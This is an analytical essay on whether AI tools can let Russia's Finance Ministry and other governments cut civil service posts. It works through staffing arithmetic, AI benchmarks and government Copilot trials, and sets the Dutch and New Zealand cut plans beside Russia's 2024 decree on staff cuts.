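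Revenue is a limited guide to how the staff cut affected the tax service's work. The service collected 61.2 trillion roubles in 2025, 8.8% more than in 2024, but average inflation was 8.7%, so revenue barely rose in real terms. In the first ten months of 2026 it rose 11% to 54.6 trillion, according to Эксперт's *Глава ФНС заявил о росте налоговых поступлений на 11% с начала года*. Part of that increase will have come from the rise in the standard VAT rate from 20% to 22% in January. Revenue is also a poor measure of workload, because 3,573 large taxpayers provide 53% of the service's federal revenue, and they would not file twice as many returns if their profits doubled. The figures do suggest that the cut did not cause a visible collapse in collection, at least in its first months.

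My best reading of all this would need data that the service probably has.

The tax service calculated the staff it needed by function and region, so it could show where posts were cut. If most of the cuts were in VAT checks and debt collection, software and the new law would be the likely causes. If every function lost about the same share of its posts, a target set from above, such as the 2024 decree on staff cuts, would be more likely.

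### AI tools elsewhere in the Finance Ministry group

Four other bodies showed AI tools at the October session. РИА Новости's report names the tools but does not explain how they work, so the last column of the table is an inference about which work each tool could shorten.

| Body | What it does | Tool it showed | Work that might shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Treasury | Handles and monitors the state's payments | AI in procurement, and a platform of AI agents that analyses subsidies | Reading contracts and recipients' reports |
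| Rosimushchestvo | Manages federal property | A system that analyses data on federal property | Comparing records on buildings and land |
| Federal Assay Chamber | Supervises trade in precious metals and stones | AI in inspections | Choosing whom to inspect, checking reports |
| Rosalkogoltabakkontrol | Regulates alcohol and tobacco | AI in providing state services | Checking applications, for example for licences |

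The Treasury's subsidy platform looks the most likely to reduce staff numbers, since subsidies produce a steady flow of similar documents. Rosimushchestvo's system might require more staff. If it finds a neglected federal building, an official has to visit it, establish who is using it and perhaps take them to court to recover it for the state.

Like the ministry's own tools, these came without staffing figures.

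### The Government Office's 40 services

A week before Siluanov's remark, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko made a stronger claim about productivity. Grigorenko heads the Government Office, whose staff prepare the cabinet's decisions and follow up on them. He said the office had introduced 40 services that use AI, according to Белкин's *В аппарате правительства внедрили десятки ИИ-сервисов для ускорения работы* (2026), on the news site Вести.

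The one service Siluanov described in detail records meetings through a microphone in his office and uses software to turn the recording into draft minutes. This is a good use of the technology, because writing minutes is dull and attendees can correct the draft. He said he also uses AI himself to search for information and analyse large amounts of data.

Grigorenko said that if AI handles all routine operations, decisions come several times faster and productivity grows by "double-digit figures". He did not say how his office measured either. "Double-digit" covers anything from 10% to 99%. With the same workload, an office of 1,000 people could manage with 909 if it became 10% more productive, or 667 if it became 50% more productive. Grigorenko also did not say that the 40 services already cover all routine work.

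Making decisions faster is different from raising productivity. If a document waits four days in a queue and takes an hour to read, software that sends it straight to the right person will make it move much faster, but that person will still spend an hour reading it. Grigorenko did not mention reducing the number of posts.

### The paperwork reform

Grigorenko also oversees a reform that began in 2026 in 50 federal executive bodies and covers 11 areas of work, from drafting regulations to supplying offices. In June, the government reported results from one ministry, which it did not name, in *Оптимизация процессов повысила эффективность работы государственного аппарата* (Правительство России, 2026). The ministry's volume of paper documents fell by 86% and its volume of internal documents by 81%. It also halved the number of duplicate paper letters it registers.

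These results concern simpler procedures, and the government does not mention AI in its account of them. Officials track unnecessary documents, paper documents, manual data entry (counted in clicks) and superfluous approvals, all of which a ministry can reduce by abolishing a form.

The figures come from one ministry out of 50, and officials discussed them at an economic forum, where governments usually present favourable examples. Moving a memo from paper to a screen saves printing and carrying, but somebody still has to write and read it. The 81% fall in internal documents may have saved more work, because some of those memos may no longer be written at all. If a department used to produce 100 a day and each took ten minutes to write and read, an 81% cut would save 13.5 hours a day, which is nearly two people's work, though spread over the whole department.

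The government says the reform has shortened waiting times for public services and sped up decisions. It doesn't report any reduction in posts, and none of the four measures counts staff or working hours.

The reform also makes it harder to attribute any later staff cuts to AI. Removing an approval saves all the time officials spent on it, while AI can save only part of that time, and none once the approval is gone. Ministries that simplify their procedures first will gain less from AI than expected from early demonstrations, but the simplification will probably make them better run.

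## How saved working time becomes surplus posts

Russian agencies have described the effects of automation in minutes, percentages and person-years, but the government sets staff ceilings in posts. Converting these figures into posts takes a little arithmetic and several assumptions, which matter more than the arithmetic.

A task is a piece of work, such as deciding which department should get a letter. A job is the set of tasks one person does, and a post is a position on an agency's staff list, whether or not anyone fills it. Software usually takes over individual tasks rather than whole jobs, so an agency can spare a post only if the job's other tasks also disappear or someone else has time to do them.

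### The arithmetic

A rough formula for the number of surplus posts is:

**surplus posts = (documents per month × minutes saved per document − minutes spent checking and correcting) ÷ monthly working minutes of one employee**

Suppose an office handles 10,000 documents a month and software saves 5 minutes on each, as the Finance Ministry hopes it will in document routing. The office would save 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours, a month. That is the work of about five full-time employees at 165 hours each. If an employee spends one minute checking each document, the saving falls to about four.

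The result depends heavily on the number of documents. With 1,000 a month instead of 10,000, the same software would save half a post before any checking.

The formula also gives hours saved in any month the same weight, which doesn't suit budget work. If an agency employs just enough people to cope with the rush before the draft budget is due, it can manage with fewer only if it saves hours during that rush, rather than in a quieter month such as February.

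### Five posts or none

Routing 10,000 documents a month at 7 minutes each takes about seven full-time employees. If seven clerks in one registry do only this work, and software cuts the time to 3 minutes per document, including the check, the office will need only three of them. But if 100 employees each route 100 documents a month alongside their other work, each saves about 5% of their time before checking, or 24 minutes a day, and no post becomes surplus.

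If AI saves 5% of working time, a department needs about 20 people to free one post. Departments of ten would each save only half a post, so they would have to pool work to free a whole one, for example by moving all routing to a single registry. The tax service has done something similar with its centralised units.

Clerks pooled in a central registry know less about each department's business and have to ask. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) includes such hand-offs in an economic model of AI at work. In the model, employers fit AI into existing jobs in the short run and also redraw the jobs in the long run, which is when a 5% saving in each person's working time could produce surplus posts.

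The same difficulty affects estimates for whole governments. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, counted about 143 million complex, repetitive transactions a year between UK central government and citizens, and considered the value of saving one minute on each. At 165 working hours a month, that saving equals about 1,200 full-time equivalents. But the minutes would be spread across officials in many separate services, few of whom would save enough time to make a colleague unnecessary. Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025) dismissed this kind of calculation, remarking that "high percentages of very large numbers are very large numbers".

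### Checking what an agent has done

One minute of checking may be enough for routing a letter, but is much too little for harder paperwork. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu et al., 2026) tested eleven AI models on work that junior auditors normally do, which is fairly close to the Finance Ministry's first check of a funding request. Each agent received the files of an invented company, traced amounts back to supporting documents and filled in a spreadsheet. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met about 96% of the marking criteria, but only 69% of its spreadsheets met all of them. It got 44% of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts.

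A reviewer who doesn't know which three spreadsheets in ten contain a fault has to open all ten. The agents also explained their work in sentence fragments, which made it harder to follow. Even so, the saving could be large. The agents typically took 7 to 12 minutes, while auditors estimated that the same work would take them 2 to 12 hours, excluding senior review. If a four-hour job became an hour of review, plus an hour of repairs in three cases out of ten, the office would save about two thirds of the time.

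A second AI can do some of the reviewing. When Huang and colleagues asked models to find and correct errors in completed spreadsheets, Opus 5.5 raised the share that passed every criterion from 29% to 62%. The other 38% still failed at least one criterion, so an audit firm or a ministry would still need people to check the work.

Review also limits how much a faster model can help. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated this limit for GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. If a person reviews every output, review time alone keeps GPT-5 from making the work more than 3.6 times faster, however quickly it writes. In Lijo's theoretical model, checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so halving the errors shortens the check by a fixed number of minutes rather than by half. Employees who trust the software too much will look faster, but somebody will spend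 more time later dealing with the mistakes they miss.

Officials also have to reach the right result by the required procedure, which may include telling an applicant about a right before making a decision. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on simulated customer cases in six regulated fields. In cases about government benefits, the models reached the correct outcome 84% of the time, but did so while following the required procedure only 4% of the time. One missed step failed the whole case, and the models weren't the strongest available, so newer ones may well do better. But an agency that looked only at outcomes would count many of these cases as finished when an official still had to correct them.

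### Where else the hours go

The number of documents may not stay at 10,000. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) points out that effort has long limited demand for many public services, because objecting to a planning decision or requesting information takes time or expertise. Language models remove much of that effort. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's administration, rose by 54% in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490. The European Ombudsman (2026) attributed this partly to AI tools that suggest the office to people looking for help.

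Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and two colleagues collected 84 cases in 11 countries in which public bodies or credible observers blamed a surge in requests on AI, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. These judgments are weaker evidence than measurements, but it is plausible that AI increases requests. AI can also make requests slower to answer. The ICO, Britain's information regulator, has found that some AI-generated requests misquote the law, according to its *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026). An official then has to work out what the person is entitled to.

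When demand rises, the formula overstates how many posts an office can cut. Suppose the office's documents increase by 54%, as the Ombudsman's complaints did. The formula now gives a saving of about six posts instead of four, because there are more documents to save time on. That saving is relative to the 11 people the office would now need without the software. The office started with seven people and now needs nearly five, so it can give up only two posts.

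The tax service, which deals with the public, is more at risk of this than the Finance Ministry's budget departments, whose applicants are a limited number of other agencies. Those agencies can still use AI to write longer applications and submit more of them.

Employees may also keep the saved time. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers in South Korea in mid-2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, but there was almost no correlation between the time people saved and any change in how much they produced. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job. A manager could in principle cut posts by reclaiming that leisure, because the work still gets done. But the leisure is hard to detect, and employees who expect cuts have good reason not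 to mention it.

Some of the saved time goes into doing the remaining work better. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which one badly done task spoils the whole product. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others, whose quality now matters more. A budget specialist who no longer has to add up columns can spend more time considering whether a programme is worth funding. Siluanov's September remark suggested something similar. This may be the best use of the time, but it does not reduce the payroll.

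Federal News Network's *AI reprices public-sector knowledge work* (2026) reports that AI in US federal agencies speeds up document clearance, lets the same team do more work and delays the replacement of people who leave. Of these effects, only the delays reduce the number of employees. They are also the least painful way to cut staff, since a manager who has coped without a replacement for a year will find it hard to argue that the post is essential.

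Finally, AI systems need staff to run them. Australian officials told researchers at ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, that introducing AI took expensive groundwork and that smaller bodies struggled to pay for maintenance. If the office in the example frees four posts but hires two specialists to look after the software, it saves two posts, and less than two clerks' pay if the specialists earn more. Employers elsewhere don't seem to be fully replacing the jobs they cut. In S&P Global's survey *AI impact on employment 2026*, the share of respondents who said AI had reduced their staff over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share who said it had increased it. Because that figure counts respondents, it doesn't show how many posts disappeared.

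### When the saving is larger than the formula

Abolishing a procedure, as the paperwork reform does with unnecessary approvals, can free more posts than speeding it up. If senders addressed their documents correctly through an electronic form, the office in the example would have nothing to route or check and could cut seven posts instead of four.

The formula can also give too low a figure when an agent handles a case from start to finish. Demirer and colleagues consider work that consists of steps in a fixed order. If AI does one step, a person checks the result before the next begins, but if it does several in a row, the person checks only the final result. Adding a step to the chain therefore adds no checking time, though it raises the chance of failure.

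Suppose a case has four steps that take an official 10 minutes each, or 40 minutes by hand. A check takes 3 minutes and always finds an error, and the official then redoes by hand whatever the check covered. The average time per case depends on how reliable the AI is:

| AI gets each step right | Minutes per case, check after every step | Minutes per case, one check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 16.0 | 16.8 |
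| 95% of the time | 14.0 | 10.4 |
| 99% of the time | 12.4 | 4.6 |

At 90% the chain is slightly worse than checking every step, but at 99% it takes less than half the time. Modest improvements in the model can therefore have little effect for years and then suddenly make a large group of posts unnecessary, provided managers reorganise the work around it. This relies on the weak assumption that a 3-minute check at the end will catch an error made in the first step. The cases in which agents skipped a required notice but got the right result suggest that a final check will often miss such errors.

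Demirer and colleagues found some support for the idea in data on how people use AI now. AI does neighbouring steps together more often than chance would predict, and it does less of the work when suitable steps are scattered among unsuitable ones. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones, so automating the first few tasks in a group may add little or no output, while automating the rest adds more.

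How often AI agents can complete whole assignments varies a lot with the type of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects. In less than a year, the share of projects on which the best agent produced work a client would accept rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. The projects include animation, architecture and 3D design, so the current rate is of very little use to a finance ministry, but the speed of the increase is a reason to distrust any staffing estimate based on last year's models. However, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) cautions that tasks in such tests are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession. An official, for example, often has to find out what an applicant wants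 before starting a task.

### Why exposure is not a forecast

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne made the best-known estimate of how automation could affect whole occupations. They scored 702 American occupations by how easily computers could take them over, and put 47% of jobs at high risk. Their method drew intense criticism, as *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts. Many later researchers scored tasks instead. In a 2023 paper led by a team at OpenAI, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues called a task "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. By that test, 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

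Document routing would easily count as exposed if software really cut it from 7 minutes to 2. But the task would get the same score for a clerk in a seven-person registry, where four posts might be cut, as for an official who routes a few letters a day and whose post is safe. The share of an official's tasks that are exposed can also differ from the share of working hours those tasks take. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) therefore gives more weight to tasks that people perform continuously than to occasional ones. If exposed tasks fill 30% of an official's week, halving the time they take saves 15% of the week.

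Even that saving is only potential. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes that exposure scores don't establish whether an employer will buy the software, give it a particular task or dismiss anyone. The scores are also unstable: *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the 2023 scoring with three newer models, in which average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6.

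Scores based on American job descriptions are a doubtful guide to Russian officials' work. The International Labour Organization's index may fit somewhat better, because its researchers started from Polish data and asked 1,640 workers to judge how far AI could automate a sample of tasks, according to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026). But Polish offices differ from Russian ones, and the index still measures only what AI could do.

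Lund and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jacob Dominski and Yong Suk Lee, who updated AI exposure scores as models improved and found that employment had fallen more in highly exposed American occupations. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) shows that the risk of unemployment in such occupations began to rise before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Something other than chatbots must have started the rise and may still account for part of the difference in employment.

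## What trials of AI in other governments measured

Trials inside government offices are better evidence than exposure scores, because real officials used the tools. The large British trials suggest that an AI assistant saves an official about 20 to 30 minutes a day, but the officials estimated those savings themselves. None of the trials described here measured whether an agency needed fewer people afterwards.

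### The UK's 26 minutes a day

In the largest trial, twelve UK government organisations gave 20,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The assistant works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, where it drafts text, summarises documents and meetings, and searches a user's files. Users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

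The figure comes from a survey that 7,115 people answered near the end of the trial. They estimated their daily time saving by choosing a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts used the middle of each band, except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes. About 17% of respondents noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

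To answer such a question, officials have to guess how long the day's emails and notes would have taken without the software. People who like a tool tend to overestimate the time it saves, and 82% of these respondents did not want to go back to working without it. The method could also understate the saving, because someone who saved two hours was counted as saving one. But enthusiasm probably had a larger effect on the estimate, especially as most licence holders did not answer the survey and the keenest users were more likely to respond.

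Ministers expressed fewer doubts, calling the methodology "robust" in a written statement to the UK Parliament in 2025. The UK government said in a press release that the saving was equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back, every year. Multiplying 20,000 people by 13 days and dividing by about 230 working days gives that number. The calculation assumes that every licence holder saved as much time as the average survey respondent, although about a fifth of licence holders were not using Copilot in a typical month. If only the people who answered the survey saved time, the same calculation gives about 400.

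The press release said the time would go to "higher-value tasks" and did not present the 1,130 as surplus posts. The Government Digital Service could not determine how people spent the time they saved.

### One department's closer look

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations, evaluated its own 1,000 licences. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), found no robust evidence that time savings were leading to higher productivity.

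About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. For one week in November 2024, the department asked licence holders to record each task they used Copilot for, how long it took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. The department analysed 300 diaries, 82% of them written by volunteers. The response rate was 32%.

The analysts then subtracted the time people spent on Copilot output they threw away and on tasks they did only because Copilot was there. This cut the average saving on a data analysis task from 2 hours to 0.6 hours, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3 hours.

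Even after these deductions, the savings users reported in the diaries are nearly the same as those reported in the cross-government survey. Multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by the number of times people recorded it, then dividing the total by 300 diaries, gives about two hours a week, or roughly 25 minutes per working day.

They differ because the department also asked whether anyone was getting more done. Colleagues without licences had not noticed Copilot users becoming more productive. Some users said they had spent the time saved on more strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. But productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it, so the finding is only weak evidence that Copilot did not raise productivity.

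The department checked the diaries by having its staff watch 11 people do short set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
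| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one slow reader could account for much of the gap in the first row. The Excel row contradicts the diaries. Diary keepers believed that Copilot saved them over half an hour on each analysis, but the people under observation were slower with it and made more mistakes. The saving of nearly eight minutes on slides doesn't include the time somebody would then need to correct them.

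### Trials with a comparison group

Surveying only users has another problem, even if their estimates are accurate. Volunteers may differ from their colleagues, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen if everyone had the software. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) tried to address this by also surveying people without licences.

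That trial overlapped with the cross-government one but ran until March 2025. The department gave licences to 3,549 head-office staff, most of whom had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and none to staff in its Jobcentres. It compared answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users, adjusting for grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

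The overall saving of 19 minutes is hard to interpret because the department also reports larger savings on two individual tasks, 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 on writing emails. Either users spent longer on some of the other six tasks, or 19 minutes is the average per task rather than the daily total. It therefore isn't simply a corrected version of the 26 minutes.

The adjustment also corrects only for differences the survey covered. If the volunteers were already quick at email before they had Copilot, their speed would look like an effect of the software. A survey before the trial could have revealed this, but the department did not run one. Both groups also reported their own working times.

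Random assignment deals with the problem better. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) explains that if chance decides who gets the software, any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck is an effect of the software. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) used random assignment with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland, about 7% of its workforce.

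Participants chose either a document task or a data task and took a short test without AI. The researchers then randomly gave half of them access to a tool built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the document task, people answered questions about an insurer's long report on its financial condition. Those with AI took 33 minutes on average, against 50 for the others, and graders who did not know who had used AI scored their answers 17% higher.

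Participants timed themselves, but recording a finish time is much easier than estimating how long a task would have taken without AI. The measured saving could be too low, because everyone had to stop after 60 minutes and some people without AI may have run out of time. However, the task assumed no knowledge of insurance. A supervisor who reads these reports every year would probably gain less, because they already know where to look.

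In the data task, however, people using AI did worse. They scored 32.3 out of 40 when analysing a large insurance dataset, against 36.5 for those who worked with an ordinary Excel file, and they were not significantly faster. This agrees with what the British observers saw in Excel, but the Irish result is much stronger evidence because the trial was larger and assigned participants at random.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues also found that the AI group did well on questions whose answers were in one section of the report, but worse on those that required information from throughout it. Checking a funding request involves both kinds of work. A budget official may need only one lookup to find a missing justification, but has to read the whole application to test whether the costs, legal basis and stated purpose are consistent.

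An hour-long experiment cannot show how many hours a year people will save, because they may not often read the kind of document it used, or they may lose interest in the tool. It also cannot show what they do when they finish early.

### Other countries, and how people use the tools

French officials used a conversational assistant for ten months before the government announced in June 2026 that it would give one to all public-sector workers. The assistant cut the time people spent on writing by about 12% and on summarising documents by 16%, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). An official who writes for two hours a day would save about 14 minutes. Both reductions are much smaller than the 34% in Ireland, but I would guess they are closer to what an agency should expect, since they cover months of work rather than one well-chosen task.

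France does not intend to use the minutes saved to cut civil service jobs. Its government has said it won't accept AI that replaces civil servants or dehumanises dealings with citizens.

Australia ran one of the earliest large trials, with more than 5,765 Copilot licences between January and June 2024. Agencies nominated the participants, according to the Australian Government, so the results have the same weakness as those from volunteers. In a British trial of AI assistants for programmers, users reported a larger saving, 56 minutes a day. The evaluators thought optimism might have inflated the answers, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. Most officials don't write code, so the figure is a poor guide to the time AI would save in a ministry's budget department.

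*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what happens outside official trials. It reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries, including the UK, the US and South Africa. Of those who had used AI, 79% said it had made them more productive, but only 29% said it had raised expectations of them at work.

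If managers had noticed a large gain, they would presumably have asked for more work or reduced staff, but they may not have known about it. In the EU countries, 65% of respondents used generative AI, while only 19% said their organisation had adopted it. An agency can't plan staffing around software that its employees have started using on their own initiative.

The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, so they are probably more comfortable with technology than most public employees. Over half worked in education or healthcare, so they represent what Siluanov calls the *gossektor* (public sector) better than they represent the civil service.

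Most of these trials also tested old software. The British, Irish and Australian ones used assistants from 2024 and early 2025, while the Finance Ministry is testing agents. The poor results with data are the most likely to be out of date. The best 2026 models would probably do far better on the Irish data task than GPT-4o did, judging by the test of junior auditors' work described earlier. The findings on how people use a spare 20 minutes are less likely to be out of date, because that depends less on the model.

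### What employment records add

Employment records measure pay and hours without relying on self-report. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), a study of Denmark by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked official records of earnings and hours to survey answers about AI chatbot use. The surveys, conducted in late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect, including office clerks, accountants and teachers.

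Workers used chatbots much more when their employers encouraged it, so Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings and hours changed after ChatGPT appeared for workers with and without that encouragement. They found no significant effect on either and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week.

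This is better evidence than the American comparisons of "exposed" occupations, because Humlum and Vestergaard knew which workers used the tools. It suggests that small savings spread across many people can leave payrolls unchanged, as one would expect from the arithmetic of surplus posts. But the records cover roughly the first two years of chatbots, when few employers had reorganised work around them and AI agents were rare, so they are weak evidence about what happens if a ministry automates a whole procedure.

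### Governments that cited AI when planning cuts

By late 2026 several governments were hoping that AI would let them employ fewer people. What they had announced was mostly targets.

The largest recent reduction in government staff had causes other than AI. About 300,000 US federal employees left in 2025, according to Bloomberg calculations published in The Straits Times, after the Department of Government Efficiency under Elon Musk set out to reshape the workforce. The newspaper does not attribute their departure to software taking over their work, so any change in public services since then would be poor evidence about AI.

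In the UK, the Treasury announced £16 billion of efficiencies and savings in October 2026. It mentioned AI in places but gave no figure for how much AI would contribute. The civil service had grown by more than a third in ten years, to over 500,000. In 2024, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that the former prime minister founded, had estimated that AI could save a fifth of public-sector workers' time. Critics objected that the institute had used AI to make the estimate. A fifth of a working day is about 90 minutes, more than three times the daily saving that Copilot users reported.

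New Zealand's government linked AI to a plan to cut the public service. In a statement on 4 June 2026, the Public Service Association, a union that opposes the plan, put the cut at 8,700 people (PSA, 2026). The union accepted that AI can make public servants more productive but said no country had evidence that it could replace them on such a scale. It also accused the government of cutting IT teams just when agencies needed them to introduce AI.

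Three weeks later the union published a poll in which 53% of New Zealanders opposed using AI to replace the work of some of those leaving. The union had paid for the survey, and PSA's *Poll* (2026) appeared on the day the union launched a campaign to change the government. The result is therefore better evidence about the politics than about what AI can do. The union still described the cuts as planned, so nobody could yet have compared services before and after them.

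The Dutch plan is the closest parallel to Siluanov's remark, and much more specific. On 26 October 2026, four days after he spoke, State Secretary Eric van der Burg told parliament that the government wanted to remove 25,000 full-time posts from central government by 2035, about 16% of the total. *Dutch government jobs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the police and defence are exempt, while some ministries and agencies could lose 45% or 60% of their staff.

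Much of the plan does not involve AI. Van der Burg wants to scrap or simplify at least 500 rules a year, reduce the number of advisory bodies, standardise IT, sell buildings and provide one desk for every two employees. He also admitted that greater efficiency would not make up for all the lost staff and that the government would have to do some things less or not at all (Darroch, 2026, *Van der Burg plans to use more AI*). Siluanov has not acknowledged any such limit.

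The government expects to save €900 million in 2027, but it won't set its goals for AI until the first quarter of that year, so AI can hardly account for much of that saving. By 2035 the saving should reach €3.5 billion a year, or €140,000 for each post. That looks like more than an average official's pay, so some of the saving probably comes from buildings and purchasing.

The Dutch parliament has passed non-binding motions asking the cabinet to use AI to raise government productivity by 20%. If the amount of work stayed the same, a 20% gain would allow about 17% fewer staff, which is very close to the planned cut. The trials give little support for so large a gain. Even if all 160,000 Dutch central government officials saved 26 minutes a day, and managers could put all of that time to use, the total would equal the work of fewer than 10,000 people. The rest of the planned cut would have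 to come from better software or from the state doing less.

Earlier in 2026, Dutch ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that they wanted to make the central civil service more productive and free scarce workers for sectors such as education and healthcare. They said shrinking the service was not simply a goal in itself. Moving civil servants into schools and hospitals would reduce their number but not the size of the public sector.

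Dutch cabinets have a poor record with such targets, and Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public administration, doubts that this cabinet will do better. EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* (2026) notes that every cabinet since Ruud Lubbers took office in 1982 has wanted to shrink the government. Marieke Blom, chief economist of the Dutch bank ING, told Bloomberg that more hiring had followed earlier cuts. In a June 2026 motion, the MP Tony van Dijck put the recent increase at 30,000 officials in five years, despite announced savings (Van Dijck, 2026, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Tony van Dijck*).

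The number of Dutch central government officials rose by 41% between 2018 and 2025. Even if the Netherlands meets its target, it will have about 135,000 in 2035, nearly a fifth more than in 2018.

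## How Russia cuts government posts, and what it saves

Russia, like the Netherlands, tends to cut government posts by a fixed percentage. President Putin ordered the current round of federal cuts in October 2024, two years before Siluanov's remark. He told agencies to spend the freed money on bonuses for the remaining officials, which would leave the budget with no savings on wages.

### Staff ceilings and pay money

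The government sets a staff ceiling for each ministry and agency it runs, and the president does so for the bodies that report to him. The head of an agency then draws up a staff list within the ceiling. The head can drop a post from the list, but the agency can create another in its place unless the ceiling is also lowered.

A staff ceiling also holds when an agency gets more work. In March 2026 the government gave the Labour Ministry new duties related to the register of officials dismissed for "loss of trust", which usually means a corruption offence. Government resolution No. 272 requires the ministry to carry out these duties within its existing staff ceiling and budget. If software saves the ministry time, added work like this may use it up without reducing the number of posts.

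Agencies generally receive pay funding for every post, including empty ones. If the agency in the earlier example, with 100 posts and 88 employees, receives 60,000 roubles a month per post, it has 6 million roubles to spend and can pay its employees about 68,200 each, with the extra coming as bonuses. An agency head who struggles to keep good staff therefore has a reason to leave some posts empty.

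If the government abolishes ten of the 12 vacancies and takes back their money, nobody loses a job, but average pay falls by a tenth, from 68,200 roubles to about 61,400. If the agency keeps the money, pay stays the same and the budget saves nothing. The second option is much easier for everyone at the agency, and Putin chose something close to it in 2024.

### The 2024 decree

Decree No. 922, which Putin signed on 29 October 2024, presents the cut as a way to fund better pay. Its title refers to "additional measures" to improve the pay of federal civil servants and does not mention reducing their number. The decree covers the territorial bodies of federal agencies (their offices around the country), the staff of federal courts, and the regional offices of the Judicial Department, which administers the courts. It does not cover ministries' head offices.

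The heads of these bodies had to propose cutting their staff ceilings by at least 10%, and the government had to consider the proposals by 31 March 2025, according to *Перечень важнейших правовых актов* (2024), a summary by the Novosibirsk region's justice ministry. Offices in the Ukrainian regions that Russia has annexed are exempt. The money budgeted for pay in abolished posts goes into the bonus fund. The summary does not mention AI or any other technology.

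The cut was due by 1 July 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Preparing Mass Government Layoff* (2024), which relied on the business newspaper Kommersant. About 400,000 people worked in the territorial offices and earned an average of 60,300 roubles a month, 45% less than their colleagues at the federal agencies' head offices. That implies head-office pay of about 110,000 roubles, so the territorial offices had a problem with pay. Some agencies could reach the target by abolishing unfilled posts, according to the article, so the cut may involve fewer layoffs than its headline suggests.

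A 10% cut would not solve that problem. If 90 people share the pay of 100, each gets 11% more, which would bring the average to 67,000 roubles. The Moscow Times reported that the average could reach 80,000, depending on how many employees the cut affected. To reach 80,000 through abolished posts alone, the offices would have to lose about a quarter of their staff. If they abolish vacant posts whose funding already goes to bonuses, wages won't rise at all.

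An earlier round began in 2019, when about 10% of federal government employees lost their jobs while the state was introducing digital services, according to the same newspaper. The government later put the reform on hold because of the pandemic and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russian officials were therefore linking staff cuts to software well before they could have cited language models as the reason. But the figure was about 10% both times, and it is hard to believe that anyone derived it from what the software could do, since programs might save 3% of working time at one agency and 30% at another.

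### How far agencies have carried it out

The government does not appear to have published a count of the posts abolished by the July 2025 deadline. The best clue is the tax service's latest staff cut, which took almost two years to prepare, so the work began at around the time of the decree. The service also plans to keep the freed wages for its remaining staff, as the decree requires. It appears to have lost 18% of its staff in 2026, which is more than the decree's minimum and after its deadline. The decree may have started the process, and automation may have allowed the service to cut more posts than required.

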